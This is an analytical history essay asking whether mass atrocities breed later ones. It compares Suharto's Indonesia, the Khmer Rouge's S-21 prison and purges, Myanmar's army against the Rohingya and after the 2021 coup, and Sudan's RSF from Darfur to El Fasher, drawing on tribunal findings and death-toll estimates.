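From 1983 to 1985, soldiers and police in plain clothes shot several thousand suspected thieves, gangsters and former convicts without trial, often leaving the bodies in the street. Indonesians called the campaign Petrus, from the Indonesian for "mysterious shootings". The government at first blamed gang warfare, but Suharto admitted in his 1989 autobiography that the state was responsible and described the displayed corpses as "shock therapy".

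These victims had nothing to do with communism, so Petrus is a good example of a security apparatus applying old methods to a new problem. It was also the closest the regime came to purging its own helpers. The political scientist Benedict Anderson, in *Impunity and Reenactment* (2013), lists gangsters among the people states use to carry out mass murder. Suharto's government had used gangs to intimidate opponents at elections, and some historians suspect Petrus was partly meant to bring the gangs back under control. But the gang members were hired thugs, and the generals who had worked with them were safe.

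The army had already carried out massacres in Aceh when a separatist movement founded in 1976 began a new round of attacks there in 1989. The army responded by killing villagers it accused of supporting the rebels. Amnesty International estimated that about 2,000 civilians died between 1989 and 1993. Soldiers left bodies by the roadside as a warning, as the killers of 1965 had done.

Some people who had helped the army in 1965 now came under suspicion. Daud Beureueh, a religious leader, had promised Djuarsa in October 1965 that he would order the people of Aceh to help. In 1978 the government moved him to Jakarta to keep him away from the separatists. The suspicion had some basis, since he had once led a rebellion himself.

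### Units, methods and officers

A few senior men took part in more than one of these campaigns. Suharto led every campaign. Ali Murtopo, one of his intelligence officers in 1965, ran the secret operation to bring East Timor under Indonesian control before the invasion. Sarwo Edhie took command in West Papua in 1968, where the army was suppressing another independence movement. But Benny Murdani, who helped plan the invasion of East Timor and commanded the armed forces during most of the Petrus killings, was working abroad when the massacres of 1965 began. Most of the officers in the field in the 1990s had been children in 1965.

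The institutions involved in the killings of 1965 continued to operate long afterwards. The RPKAD, which changed its name three times and eventually became Kopassus, served in both East Timor and Aceh. Hansip, the civil defence force that received rifles in 1965 to hunt communists, also had units in occupied East Timor. In 1999, a year after Suharto fell, militias working with the army killed more than a thousand people around the time of East Timor's vote for independence. Since this violence continued after Suharto had gone, it cannot have depended on his state of mind, so habituation in the army is a better explanation than paranoia in the ruler.

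But some of these methods predated 1965. The army had relied on civilian militias since the war of independence against the Dutch in 1945–49. In 1981 it made thousands of Timorese villagers walk in lines across the hills to flush out guerrillas. It called this a "fence of legs" and had used the same tactic against Muslim rebels in West Java about twenty years earlier. An army that was already violent might have behaved much the same way in East Timor without the massacres of 1965, which would be consistent with a selection effect.

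### An enemy that no longer existed

Suharto kept warning Indonesians about the PKI long after he had destroyed it. Officials spoke of a "latent danger" of communism, meaning that communists were still present but hidden, so even a complete lack of communist activity could not disprove the warning. From 1984, state television showed a long film about the murder of the generals every 30 September, and schools made children watch it.

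The government also treated communism as hereditary. Eickhoff and colleagues describe how it told the children and other relatives of PKI members that they shared a "sin of inheritance". Officials marked the identity cards of former prisoners. In the 1980s they began to require a "clean environment". Applicants for government jobs, the armed forces and teaching had to show that their relatives had no communist past, so even a person born after 1965 could fail the test.

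The communist label was useful to the government because it could apply the label to anyone. After riots in Jakarta in July 1996, it blamed a small left-wing party of students and workers, compared it with the PKI and jailed its leaders. Kopassus soldiers abducted more than twenty activists in 1997 and 1998, thirteen of whom are still missing. Inside Indonesia's *Military Oppression* cites a report showing that anti-communist paranoia helped cause the abductions. Some officers had apparently come to believe a story that their predecessors had spread for political advantage.

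The invented communist threat has outlasted Suharto's government. Indonesia's Supreme Court confirmed in 2011 that nearly all the restrictions on former prisoners were no longer in force, but communism remains illegal. In 2017 President Joko Widodo promised to "beat up" the PKI if it ever reappeared.

The government used these warnings to justify screening, censorship and arrests, but they did not lead to another mass killing of supposed communists within Indonesia. These lesser measures were much less of a burden on the government than massacres, and they were enough to control people who remembered 1965. An actor that keeps inventing enemies may therefore become less violent towards them if the first atrocity has frightened everyone enough.

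### What 1965 changed

The army distrusted the PKI well before the massacres. Melvin shows that in 1964 the army's leaders obtained emergency powers that let them declare martial law without consulting Sukarno, and that they tested the new arrangements in exercises across Sumatra from March 1965. This order of events contradicts the claim that atrocity makes an actor paranoid. The evidence on purges contradicts it even more clearly, since the men who organised the killing had little to fear from Suharto afterwards.

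The massacres did make later atrocities more likely in another way, by putting the army in control of the state. Sukarno had also sent troops to fight, over West Papua and Malaysia, but under him the generals had to compete with the PKI and the president for influence over policy. By 1975 they had no such rivals, and no party or newspaper in Indonesia could effectively oppose the invasion of East Timor. This is an escalation effect in the strict sense, and it would have occurred even if the killing had not changed Suharto and his officers psychologically.

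## The Khmer Rouge: killing that turned on its own ranks

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from 17 April 1975 until a Vietnamese invasion drove it from power in January 1979. About a fifth of the population died in those years. The Khmer Rouge first killed soldiers and officials of the government it had just defeated. By 1978 it was killing its own regional leaders, along with more than 100,000 residents of the zone one of them governed. Unlike Suharto's generals, senior members of Pol Pot's party faced growing danger throughout his rule.

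### From the cities to the party

On the morning of 17 April 1975, Khmer Rouge troops entered the capital, Phnom Penh, and began ordering everyone to leave. The city held about two million people, many of them refugees from a five-year civil war between the Khmer Rouge and General Lon Nol's Khmer Republic. Within days, Khmer Rouge soldiers were also rounding up and shooting the republic's officers and officials.

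The party put the city people to work in rural cooperatives and on dams and canals. It called them "New People" and treated them worse than the peasants, whom it called "Base People". Cambodia and the United Nations later set up a court, the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), to try the surviving leaders. According to the ECCC's *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018), workers died of hunger, overwork and untreated illness, and supervisors threatened to kill those who worked too slowly.

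The regime persecuted minorities in different ways. It expelled more than 100,000 Vietnamese residents in 1975 and later killed nearly all who had stayed. It banned the religion of the Muslim Cham, broke up their villages after two villages rebelled in 1975, and murdered whole communities from 1977. In 2018 the court convicted Nuon Chea, the party's deputy leader, of genocide against both groups. It did not charge anyone with genocide against the ethnic Chinese, although the historian Ben Kiernan estimated that about half of them died. Many of the Chinese had lived in cities, so they suffered as New People.

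From autumn 1976 the party increasingly arrested its own members. The ECCC's *S-21 Security Centre* is an extract from the indictment of the senior leaders, so it contains allegations rather than findings, but many of its dates come from prison records. The party imprisoned its Northeast Zone secretary in September 1976. It carried out mass executions of officials from the old Northern Zone in early 1977 and from the West and Northwest Zones in early 1978. In May 1978 the leadership attacked the Eastern Zone.

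### How many people died

Most estimates of the death toll lie between one and two million, but a few exceed three million. Two demographers working for the tribunal, Ewa Tabeau and They Kheam, put the total at 1.75 to 2.2 million. According to Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results* (2010), they attributed 800,000 to 1.3 million of these deaths to violence and the rest to starvation, overwork and other causes.

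Nobody recorded the deaths as they happened, and Cambodia held no full census between 1962 and 1998. Researchers therefore estimate how many people were alive in April 1975 and in 1979, and how much of the difference is due to deaths. Each step needs assumptions. *Khmer Rouge Victim Numbers, Estimating* describes the CIA's assumption that the rural population had grown slightly, which later analysts rejected because so many peasants had died. The same article gives Judith Banister and Paige Johnson's estimate that the population was 1.8 million smaller than it would otherwise have been, with excess deaths making up 1.05 million of the gap. The rest of such a gap consists of people who fled and children who were never born.

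The number of Cambodians alive when the Khmer Rouge took power in April 1975 is uncertain because estimates of earlier deaths in the civil war and the American bombing differ. Higher estimates of those deaths imply fewer deaths under the Khmer Rouge. The National Research Council's *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises* (2001) cites estimates of 300,000 war deaths or fewer. But the demographer Patrick Heuveline, in The Phnom Penh Post's *Statistics mass murder*, said that researchers could disagree by 100,000 about the bombing alone and that he could not decide between them. Heuveline ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions, and 95% of them gave between 1.2 and 2.8 million excess deaths for the Khmer Rouge years.

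The highest estimates of the death toll rely on surveys of graves. Surveyors have put the number of bodies at the regime's execution sites at about 1.1 million, and the researcher Craig Etcheson suggested that the full toll might be three million. Kiernan, whose own estimate is 1.67 to 1.87 million, objected that the survey was incomplete and could not support such a total.

### How S-21 produced enemies

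S-21 was a secret prison in a former Phnom Penh high school. Kaing Guek Eav, a former mathematics teacher known as Duch, ran it from March 1976. When he and his staff fled in January 1979, they left behind more than 4,000 confessions. The historian David Chandler used these archives for his book on the prison and later testified at Duch's trial. The ECCC's *Judgement* (2010) in that trial gives a breakdown of the known prisoners:

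| Where the prisoners came from | Number |
|---|---|
| The regime's own army | 5,609 |
| The party and its government offices | 4,371 |
| Neither | 1,751 |
| Unknown | 542 |
| Total | 12,273 |

The regime's own soldiers and officials made up about 81% of the list. It also includes 155 former members of the prison's staff and 583 wives of other people. The true total was higher, since the staff did not register children who arrived with their parents. Chandler's *Voices from S-21* puts the total at more than 14,000 prisoners, of whom fewer than a dozen survived.

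S-21 was one of 196 known security centres, and its main task was to deal with suspects from the party and army, so the 81% figure does not describe the regime's victims in general. The people on its list account for at most about 1.5% of the violent deaths that the tribunal's demographers estimated. As in Stalin's terror, most of the dead had never belonged to the party.

The ECCC reconstructed how the prison turned one suspect into several:

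1. The party leadership decided on an arrest, usually with the head of the suspect's unit. Some officials received a summons to a meeting in Phnom Penh and found guards waiting.
2. Clerks recorded the prisoner's name, job and place of origin, and a photographer took a picture. Interrogators treated the prisoner's presence at S-21 as proof of guilt, so their job was to find out the details of the crime.
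3. A "cold" team questioned without violence, a "hot" team used it at once, and a "chewing" team mixed the two over a longer period. Prisoners often moved back and forth between them.
4. The prisoner wrote a political life story, admitting to work for the CIA, the Soviet KGB or Vietnam. A confession that did not name other traitors was unacceptable.
5. Duch read the confession, marked what was missing and sent it back for more torture if he was dissatisfied. On one he wrote, "Not yet confessed. To be tortured."
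6. He passed the finished text to his superiors, with a summary and a list of the people it named. They used it to choose whom to arrest next.
7. Once Duch judged the confession complete, guards took the prisoner away and killed him.

Bou Meng, one of the few survivors of S-21, told the court that interrogators beat him while asking who had brought him into the CIA. He could not answer because he did not know what the CIA was. Stalin's interrogators had demanded names in much the same way, but every prisoner at S-21 was supposed to die, so almost nobody there lived to withdraw an accusation.

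### How the list grew

Suppose each prisoner names ten people, and the leaders arrest a fixed share of them, none of whom was already in prison. If each confession leads to *R* new arrests, one prisoner will have become this many after *n* rounds:

$$1+R+R^2+\dots+R^n$$

The table shows the total after six rounds:

| Share of named people arrested | New arrests per confession (*R*) | Total arrests |
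|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | about 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 7 |
| 20% | 2 | 127 |
| 30% | 3 | 1,093 |

Interrogators can obtain as many names as they like by torture, so how far a purge spreads depends mainly on how many of those names the leaders act on. The purge dies out if each confession leads to fewer than one new arrest on average, but if it leads to more than one, the purge grows until the names start to overlap or someone stops it. Stalin eventually stopped his purge, but the Khmer Rouge leaders never stopped theirs. By Duch's account, Nuon Chea told him on 2 or 3 January 1979, days before Phnom Penh fell, to kill everyone still in the prison.

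The arrest of Koy Thuon, the minister of commerce and former secretary of the Northern Zone, seems to have set off a chain of this kind. The indictment dates his arrest to January 1977. More than 80 people from his old zone entered S-21 in February, and arrests from Sector 106, around Siem Reap, peaked in March. His confession lists some of those arrested as members of his "traitorous network."

This timing does not prove that the confession caused the arrests. The leaders knew who had worked for Koy Thuon and might have arrested those people anyway. The ECCC found that confessions also served the leaders' political interests by justifying arrests. But the leaders kept nearly all of the confessions secret. If the confessions had been only a pretext, it is hard to see why the leaders wanted such long ones, with summaries and lists. More likely, they took at least some of the contents seriously.

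Duch knew that much of the information was false. He had little reason to warn his superiors, because he wanted them to see how thorough he was, and an interrogator who found no traitors would have looked incompetent or disloyal. As a result, Pol Pot, like Stalin, kept hearing about enemies who did not exist.

### The purge of the Eastern Zone

The Eastern Zone, along the border with Vietnam, had about 1.7 million inhabitants. Kiernan writes in *Genocide and Resistance in Southeast Asia* that until 1977 Cambodians generally considered it the safest place to live under the regime. Its secretary, Sao Phim, had fought the French as a guerrilla and sat on the party's top committee. According to the ECCC's *Sao Phim*, a profile based on the tribunal's findings, he ordered attacks on Vietnam as Pol Pot wanted and reported on the removal of Cham people from his zone. He also helped to purge the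 zone.

The main attack began on 25 May 1978. Meas Soeurn, whose father was Sao Phim's deputy, told the tribunal that the purge was meant to remove all the zone's officials. The Cambodia Daily's *Son of Deputy Zone Leader Tells Khmer Rouge Tribunal of Purges* reports that helicopters dropped leaflets accusing Sao Phim of "selling his head to Vietnam". Sao Phim shot himself on 2 or 3 June as Pol Pot's forces closed in.

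Sao Phim's behaviour suggests that he did not plot with Vietnam, although Nuon Chea's lawyers later argued that he did. The Cambodia Daily's *Khmer Rouge Tribunal Hears Ambush, Commander's Suicide* reports the objection that he tried to reason with Pol Pot when he could have crossed the border. A former subordinate also testified that he never heard Sao Phim discuss rebellion. The regime's rules may help explain why Sao Phim waited so long. Party bodies could report to the leadership but not communicate with one another, so zone leaders had no easy way to compare the accusations against them.

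Troops from the centre and two other zones killed most of the Eastern Zone's party leaders within a week, then began killing civilians. Kiernan estimates in *Rebel Revolutionaries* that more than 100,000 civilians, and possibly as many as 250,000, had died by December. S-21 received close to 500 prisoners from the zone in June, so nearly all the victims died without confessing there. The killers did not need confessions because they treated living in the zone as evidence of treason.

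Some of the zone's officers, led by Heng Samrin and Chea Sim, fought back, and survivors escaped into Vietnam. One soldier told the tribunal that guards had ordered his group to strip before their execution so that anyone who fled would be easy to spot. According to Cambodia Tribunal Monitor, he jumped into a river under fire, swam away and crossed the border, where Vietnamese soldiers rescued him from another Khmer Rouge unit. He then joined a Vietnamese-backed force to return and fight the regime.

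Vietnam invaded on 25 December 1978 and took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. Heng Samrin became head of the new government. Hun Sen, an Eastern Zone officer who had fled an earlier round of purges in 1977, became its foreign minister and later ruled Cambodia for decades. Pol Pot had accused loyal easterners of working with Vietnam, and his attack left the survivors little choice but to work with the Vietnamese.

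The Vietnamese army did most of the fighting that defeated Pol Pot, and Vietnam had its own reasons to invade, including Khmer Rouge raids that had killed Vietnamese villagers. But the defectors gave Vietnam Cambodian allies who could form a government, and the purge had destroyed experienced units that might have defended the border.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that governments use mass killing to stay in power. Pol Pot was already at war with a stronger neighbour when he killed the commanders who faced it. He may have thought the danger left him no choice, because Vietnamese troops had pushed deep into the zone in late 1977 and he could have blamed treason for his army's failure to stop them. But an army that has just lost a battle usually needs its remaining soldiers, and massacring the civilians around them did nothing to strengthen the border.

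### Race, class and control

Historians disagree about what drove the killing. Kiernan, in *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996), argued that ideas about race mattered more than ideas about class, and that the leadership's struggle for central control explains much of the rest. His best evidence on race is the treatment of the Vietnamese. The purge of the Eastern Zone fits both parts of his argument. The regime accused the zone's people, most of them ethnic Khmer, of having "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds", and Kiernan traces the purge back to mid-1976, when the centre began to interfere more in a zone that had kept some independence.

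Michael Vickery, in *Cambodia 1975–1982* (1984), saw a peasant revolution whose leaders had limited control over its violence, and he stressed how much conditions varied by region. Steve Heder, another specialist on the Khmer Rouge, later objected that Kiernan gave too much weight to race and too little to the party's Marxism. Class explains the treatment of the New People better than race does, because most of them were ethnic Khmer, like the people who starved them.

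A secret party decision of 30 March 1976 shows that the leadership authorised the killing centrally, which counts against the idea of a revolution out of control. It gave four sets of bodies the right to "smash", or kill, people inside and outside the party: the committees running the zones, the independent sectors and the central offices, and the army's general staff. Chandler told the tribunal that it was the nearest thing to a "smoking gun". But the decision also let regional officials choose many of the victims, so differences between zones are to be expected. By 1978 the centre could send troops against one of its largest zones, so its control had grown considerably.

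Economic failure helps explain why the search for enemies moved into the party. The leaders demanded three tons of rice per hectare from exhausted people with few tools. According to the ECCC, the zones' reports usually emphasised the hunt for enemies, and often included less information about production as a result. A local leader who admitted to a poor harvest risked looking like a saboteur, so it was safer to write about saboteurs he had caught. The Phnom Penh Post's *Tuol Sleng* describes how the confessions from S-21 then supported Pol Pot's belief that hidden enemies caused the country's setbacks.

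This explanation comes closest to the claim that one atrocity leads to others. Forced labour and the emptying of the cities helped to ruin the economy, and the leaders blamed the results on traitors. The explanation works even if Pol Pot was no more suspicious in 1978 than in 1975, because he had many more failures to explain. It explains the murder of the Vietnamese and Cham much less well.

### Suspicion before 1975

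The party was suspicious long before it took Phnom Penh. Its founders began organising it in 1959 to free Cambodian communism from Vietnamese influence, and its members had to keep its leadership secret. From 1970, about a thousand Cambodian communists who had lived in Hanoi came home to join the civil war. The leaders suspected them of being Vietnamese agents and had killed most of them by 1975.

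The Khmer Rouge had also used the methods of S-21 before it took power. In July 1971 the party put Duch in charge of M-13, a camp for suspected spies in territory it already controlled. The ECCC found that his staff beat prisoners with bamboo, sent confessions to his superiors and executed the prisoners afterwards. Duch already suspected that much of what the prisoners confessed was untrue. Many of his M-13 staff later moved with him to S-21.

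M-13 could count as the first atrocity, since the claim does not require a movement to be in power. But the party set up the camp because it was already looking for spies, so the suspicion came before the killing there. This supports a selection effect. The Khmer Rouge leaders were ready to kill communists they considered disloyal years before they took power.

The Khmer Rouge suspected more people after 1975. In December 1976 Pol Pot warned the party about "microbes" inside it that would rot it if left alone. The danger reached even Vorn Vet, who had supervised Duch at M-13 until 1973 and rose to the party's top committee. He arrived at S-21 as a prisoner in November 1978.

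The treatment of suspects also became harsher. M-13 had a second section, run by Duch's deputy, where the party could re-educate prisoners and release them. S-21 had a labour camp outside the city that was supposed to do the same, but Duch told the court that it seldom released anyone and that its prisoners were generally meant to die.

The clearest evidence that people changed concerns the guards rather than the leaders. Duch recruited poor teenagers with little schooling because he wanted staff nobody else had trained. He told the court that they "changed their nature" from gentle to cruel, and that his teaching was responsible. As the defendant, he had some reason to present himself as honest and remorseful, but this admission added to his own guilt. His account describes people in the security apparatus becoming used to cruelty, but the leaders they were serving by 1978 had been suspicious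 from the beginning.

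## Myanmar's army and Sudan's Rapid Support Forces: the same organisations, new victims

The Khmer Rouge lost power after less than four years. Myanmar's army and Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have lasted longer, so their records show what an armed organisation does after it gets away with an atrocity. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. In 2021 it overthrew the elected government and began killing people from the country's Bamar majority. The RSF grew out of militias that massacred non-Arab villagers in Darfur, in western Sudan, from 2003. It killed protesters in the capital in 2019 and carried out new massacres in Darfur in 2023 and 2025.

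### Myanmar's army up to 2017

Myanmar has been in civil war for almost all of the time since independence in 1948. In the 1960s its army adopted a policy called "Four Cuts", which aims to cut rebels off from food, money, intelligence and recruits. Villagers supplied all four, so soldiers burned villages and forced people to move. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the army had deliberately targeted civilians for decades. The Daily Star's *HALLMARKS OF MYANMAR ARMY'S OPS* reproduces these findings.

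Army operations had already driven about 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991–92, though most later returned. The army had also attacked the Bamar majority before soldiers shot Bamar protesters in 2021. In 1988 it crushed a pro-democracy uprising, killing perhaps 3,000 people, many of them Bamar.

In October 2016 a small Rohingya armed group attacked border police in Rakhine State, and the army responded with what it called "clearance operations". The group attacked again in August 2017, killing about a dozen members of the security forces, and the army began a far larger campaign of massacre, rape and arson. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, found that Myanmar's forces killed around 10,000 Rohingya, according to Outlook India's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingya, Cites 10,000 Deaths*. Nobody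 counted the bodies, but Médecins Sans Frontières surveyed survivors in the refugee camps and estimated that violence killed at least 6,700 people in the first month.

The UN's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) covers Kachin and Shan States as well as Rakhine, and describes consistent patterns of abuse by the army since 2011. The investigators wanted prosecutors to investigate the commander in chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and five other named officers for genocide. Two of the five commanded the 33rd and 99th Light Infantry Divisions. Amnesty International had already singled out both divisions as repeat abusers in Kachin and northern Shan, as the Burmese news outlet DVB reported. Amnesty published that finding in June 2017, about two months before the army sent the divisions to Rakhine.

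| | Before the Rohingya campaign | Rakhine, 2017 | After the 2021 coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Aung Hlaing | Directed a 2009 offensive in Shan State; commander in chief from 2011 | Commander in chief | Head of the junta, then president |
| 33rd Division | Abuses in Kachin and Shan | Its soldiers took part in killing ten men at Inn Din | In Mandalay when security forces shot two protesters dead in February 2021 |
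| 99th Division | Abuses in Kachin and Shan | Massacre of hundreds at Min Gyi | Local reports blame its soldiers for killing 17 people at Tar Taing in March 2023 |

How the army deploys its troops can explain part of what looks like habituation here. Headquarters sends its mobile light infantry divisions wherever it expects serious fighting, so the same ones would appear in several campaigns even if violence had not changed them. Many of the soldiers in Mandalay in 2021 may never have been in Rakhine. The table is better evidence about the generals, who knew what these divisions had done and kept using them.

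### The coup and after

Aung San Suu Kyi's party won the election of November 2020, and Min Aung Hlaing seized power on 1 February 2021. Millions protested, at first almost all unarmed. By the end of March security forces had killed more than 500 people. Opponents of the coup then formed armed groups, many of them in Sagaing and Magway, Bamar farming regions that had been fairly peaceful for decades. The army responded with methods it had used in its wars against minorities. By 2025 the monitoring group Data for Myanmar had counted more than 100,000 burned houses, most in Sagaing.

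The UN human rights office verified that the army had killed more than 6,000 civilians between the coup and early 2025. That is a minimum, because investigators cannot reach much of the country. By August 2024 the fighting had driven more than three million people from their homes, and UN investigators warned that month that the army's crimes had "escalated at an alarming rate" (The Star, *War crimes escalating in Myanmar*, 2024).

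Myanmar's air force did much of the killing. In April 2023 it bombed a crowd in the Sagaing village of Pazigyi and killed about 160 people. UN News (2025) describes investigations into air attacks on schools, homes and hospitals, including some carried out in the days after the March 2025 earthquake, while rescuers were still working. The army was short of recruits and had lost control of large areas, but a few pilots could still attack villages its soldiers could no longer reach.

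In 2024, Myanmar's army rounded up more than a thousand Rohingya men and boys and made them fight on its side as it lost ground in Rakhine to the Arakan Army, an ethnic Rakhine force. Paranoia does not explain this well, because an organisation that saw every Rohingya as a mortal enemy would hardly have given them guns. The generals seem to have treated them as expendable, which fits the view of violence as a tool.

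### From the Janjaweed to the RSF

In 2003 rebels from Darfur's Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa communities attacked government forces. President Omar al-Bashir's army was already fighting in the south, so his government armed Arab militias, which became known as the Janjaweed, and let them take land and livestock from the rebels' communities. *Patterns of mortality rates in Darfur conflict* (Degomme and Guha-Sapir, 2010) estimated about 300,000 excess deaths between 2003 and 2008, mostly from disease.

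Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a former camel trader known as Hemedti, commanded one of the militias. In 2013 the government organised many of these fighters into the RSF and put Hemedti in charge. Bashir used them to fight rebels and to protect himself from a coup by his own generals. But when mass protests threatened his government in April 2019, Hemedti joined the generals who removed him.

On 3 June 2019, RSF fighters led an attack on a protest camp outside army headquarters in Khartoum, where people were demanding civilian rule. They shot and raped protesters and threw bodies into the Nile. Hemedti was then deputy head of the ruling council, and that August he became the second most powerful man in Sudan's transitional government. In 2021 he and the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, forced the civilians out of the government. The two men then quarrelled over a plan to merge the RSF into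 the army, and their forces went to war in April 2023.

| Attack | Main victims | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Khartoum, June 2019 | Pro-democracy protesters | 87 by the official inquiry, at least 127 by a doctors' committee |
| El Geneina, 2023 | Masalit | 10,000–15,000 |
| Zamzam camp, April 2025 | Displaced people, mostly Fur | More than 1,000 |
| El Fasher, October 2025 | Zaghawa and Fur | At least 6,000 in three days |

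The El Geneina estimate comes from a UN panel of experts that relied on intelligence sources, so it is less certain than its narrow range suggests. For El Fasher, the UN human rights office counted at least 4,400 people killed in the city and 1,600 killed while fleeing. Darfur's governor, Minni Minnawi, put the toll at 27,000, according to Al Mayadeen English's *ICC Determines RSF Committed Crimes Against Humanity in El Fasher* (2026). Minnawi leads an armed group that was defending the city, which is a reason for caution about his figure, but the UN's count is only a minimum.

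### El Geneina and El Fasher

The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) found that the RSF used much the same method in both cities. In El Geneina, its fighters and allied Arab militias blocked escape routes, attacked displacement camps and clinics, killed community leaders and razed whole neighbourhoods.

The RSF had more time to prepare at El Fasher. It besieged the city for about 18 months, shelled markets and communal kitchens, and stopped food trucks until people were eating animal feed. It dug trenches and built earth walls around the city, which helped it catch people who tried to leave. The army withdrew on 25 October 2025, and the RSF entered the next morning. Its fighters separated men from women and children at the exits from the city and shot many of the men in groups. They killed more than 460 people at the Saudi Hospital, the city's last working hospital.

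Some of the city's defenders were real enemies of the RSF, including fighters from movements with Zaghawa leaders. But the RSF made little attempt to tell them from civilians, and people could be killed just for living in the wrong place, as in Cambodia's Eastern Zone. Near the airport, its fighters asked people whether they were soldiers, civilians or "Falangiyat", a slur that refers to a person's supposed ethnicity and loyalty, and killed the men whatever they answered.

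Survivors' accounts of what RSF fighters said link the killings in El Fasher directly to earlier massacres. Several heard fighters threaten an extermination like the one the RSF had inflicted on the Masalit. At Jabal Wana, outside the city, fighters told people that killing them in 2003 would have saved the trouble of fighting them in 2023. This fits Helen Fein's point that killers return for the survivors. Many of the people attacked in El Fasher were not new victims, as they had been living in camps around the city since the Janjaweed drove them from their villages in 2003 and 2004.

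A UN panel of experts cited an RSF commander who confirmed that senior officers had ordered sexual violence against non-Arab women, according to Sudan Tribune's *UN experts say Sudan’s RSF commanders ordered rape, killings in El Fasher* (2026). The panel identified Hemedti's deputy and brother, Abdel Rahim Dagalo, as the highest-ranking officer present.

### What the killers gained

Both organisations learned that atrocities carried little risk of punishment. The massacre at Inn Din was a rare case in which Myanmar's army punished anyone for the campaign of 2017. A military court sentenced seven soldiers to ten years in prison, but the army released them after less than one. Two Reuters journalists who had uncovered the massacre spent longer in prison than the soldiers did, more than 500 days.

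Impunity is too common to explain much by itself. Most armies protect their own soldiers from prosecution, but few commit genocide. Atrocities could more plausibly lead to others when they also bring power and money.

Hemedti gained both rank and wealth. He was a trader who became a militia commander through the war in Darfur, and commanding the militia led to his becoming a general and then deputy head of state. In 2017 the RSF took control of the gold mines at Jebel Amer in North Darfur from a rival Janjaweed leader, and a company owned by Hemedti's family traded the gold. He also earned money by sending fighters to Yemen on behalf of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Human Rights Watch accuses the Emirates of continuing to arm the RSF (*UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur*, 2026), which the Emirati government denies. The RSF and its allies also made money from prisoners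 at El Fasher, demanding between about $300 and $10,000 for each release, according to Sudan Tribune.

The Myanmar army built its wealth long before 2017, through two conglomerates that own banks, factories, and jade and ruby mines. The Rohingya campaign still brought in some money. In a 2019 report on the army's businesses, UN investigators found that 45 companies and organisations gave the army more than $10 million after its leaders asked for donations to support the operations in Rakhine. That is a small sum for an army of this size, but the donors' willingness to give it shows how little support the generals lost at home over the campaign.

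A force that can pay its own fighters does not need a parliament to fund it, and it can survive losing its patron. The RSF kept fighting after it broke with the government that had created it. The Darfur campaign of 2003 produced an armed organisation with an interest in its own survival, and that organisation carried out the later massacres. Without the first campaign, Hemedti would probably have had no army to lead into El Fasher. As in Indonesia, this escalation does not depend on anyone's psychology.

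Myanmar's record supports a selection effect more strongly. Its army was burning villages in the 1960s and shooting Bamar demonstrators in 1988, so by 2017 it had little left to learn about attacking civilians. The genocide may have made Min Aung Hlaing more confident that he could survive foreign outrage, but the army seems to have done little after the coup that it had not been willing to do before, apart from its heavy use of aircraft.

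### Was it the wars?

Perhaps the earlier atrocities mattered much less than the wars. Myanmar and Sudan have both had civil wars for most of the years since independence, and soldiers fighting rebels who live among civilians often kill the civilians. The timing supports this. Myanmar's campaigns against the Rohingya in 2016 and 2017 both followed insurgent attacks, and the massacres in El Geneina began within weeks of war breaking out between the RSF and the army.

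Other forces in the same wars have also committed atrocities. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) describes forced labour, arbitrary detention and war crimes against the Rohingya by the Arakan Army, which was founded only in 2009 and had no part in the genocide. This suggests that war and ethnic rivalry can lead a force to commit serious crimes even if it has no long history of them. In Sudan, allAfrica's *RSF Conducted 'Organised, Calculated Campaign' of Atrocities in El Fasher* reports that the International Criminal Court's prosecutors are documenting alleged crimes by the army as well as the RSF. The Sudanese army also has a long record of atrocities, so its case does not help show whether that record or the war itself explains its alleged crimes.

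But war cannot explain the killings in Khartoum in 2019, where the RSF attacked unarmed people sitting in a street, or those in Myanmar's cities in the first weeks after the coup. In central Myanmar, the army killed protesters before its opponents took up arms, so the atrocities came before the war. Sudan's war of 2023 also depended on earlier atrocities, because the RSF, one of the two sides, existed only as a result of them. Past violence and repeated war therefore overlap as explanations.

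Myanmar's lawyers argued at the ICJ that the army had been fighting insurgents. The judges found no evidence that soldiers had distinguished between civilians and fighters, and a majority concluded that an intent to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya was the only reasonable inference. They also held that this intent could coexist with a military aim, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). The insurgent attacks may explain why the campaign began when it did, but not why soldiers killed children and prevented Rohingya births.

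### Where the court cases stand

On 19 November 2026, the ICJ held Myanmar responsible for committing genocide, by nine votes to six. It was the court's first such finding against any state. IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, from the UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar, lists the orders. Myanmar must investigate and punish suspects, let the Rohingya return safely, compensate them, and report within two years on what it has done. The judges also found that Myanmar had broken a January 2020 order to preserve evidence.

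A week later Min Aung Hlaing said that Myanmar would not comply with requirements it considered "inappropriate", according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar will not comply with ‘inappropriate’ parts of genocide ruling*. He is now president, after an election that Human Rights Watch calls fraudulent. The ICJ cannot enforce its judgments. The UN Security Council can act on them, but Human Rights Watch notes that the Council has never used this power.

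Only the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, could put the generals on trial in The Hague. Its prosecutor requested a warrant against Min Aung Hlaing in November 2024 for deporting and persecuting the Rohingya. TRT World's *ICC requests arrest warrants for head of Myanmar's military regime* explains that the case rests on crimes that ended in Bangladesh, because Bangladesh is a member of the court and Myanmar is not. The judges had still not ruled more than a year later, a delay that Gunness calls unprecedented in *What’s the point of the ICC if it won’t give Myanmar justice?* A court in Argentina issued its own warrant for Min Aung Hlaing in February 2025.

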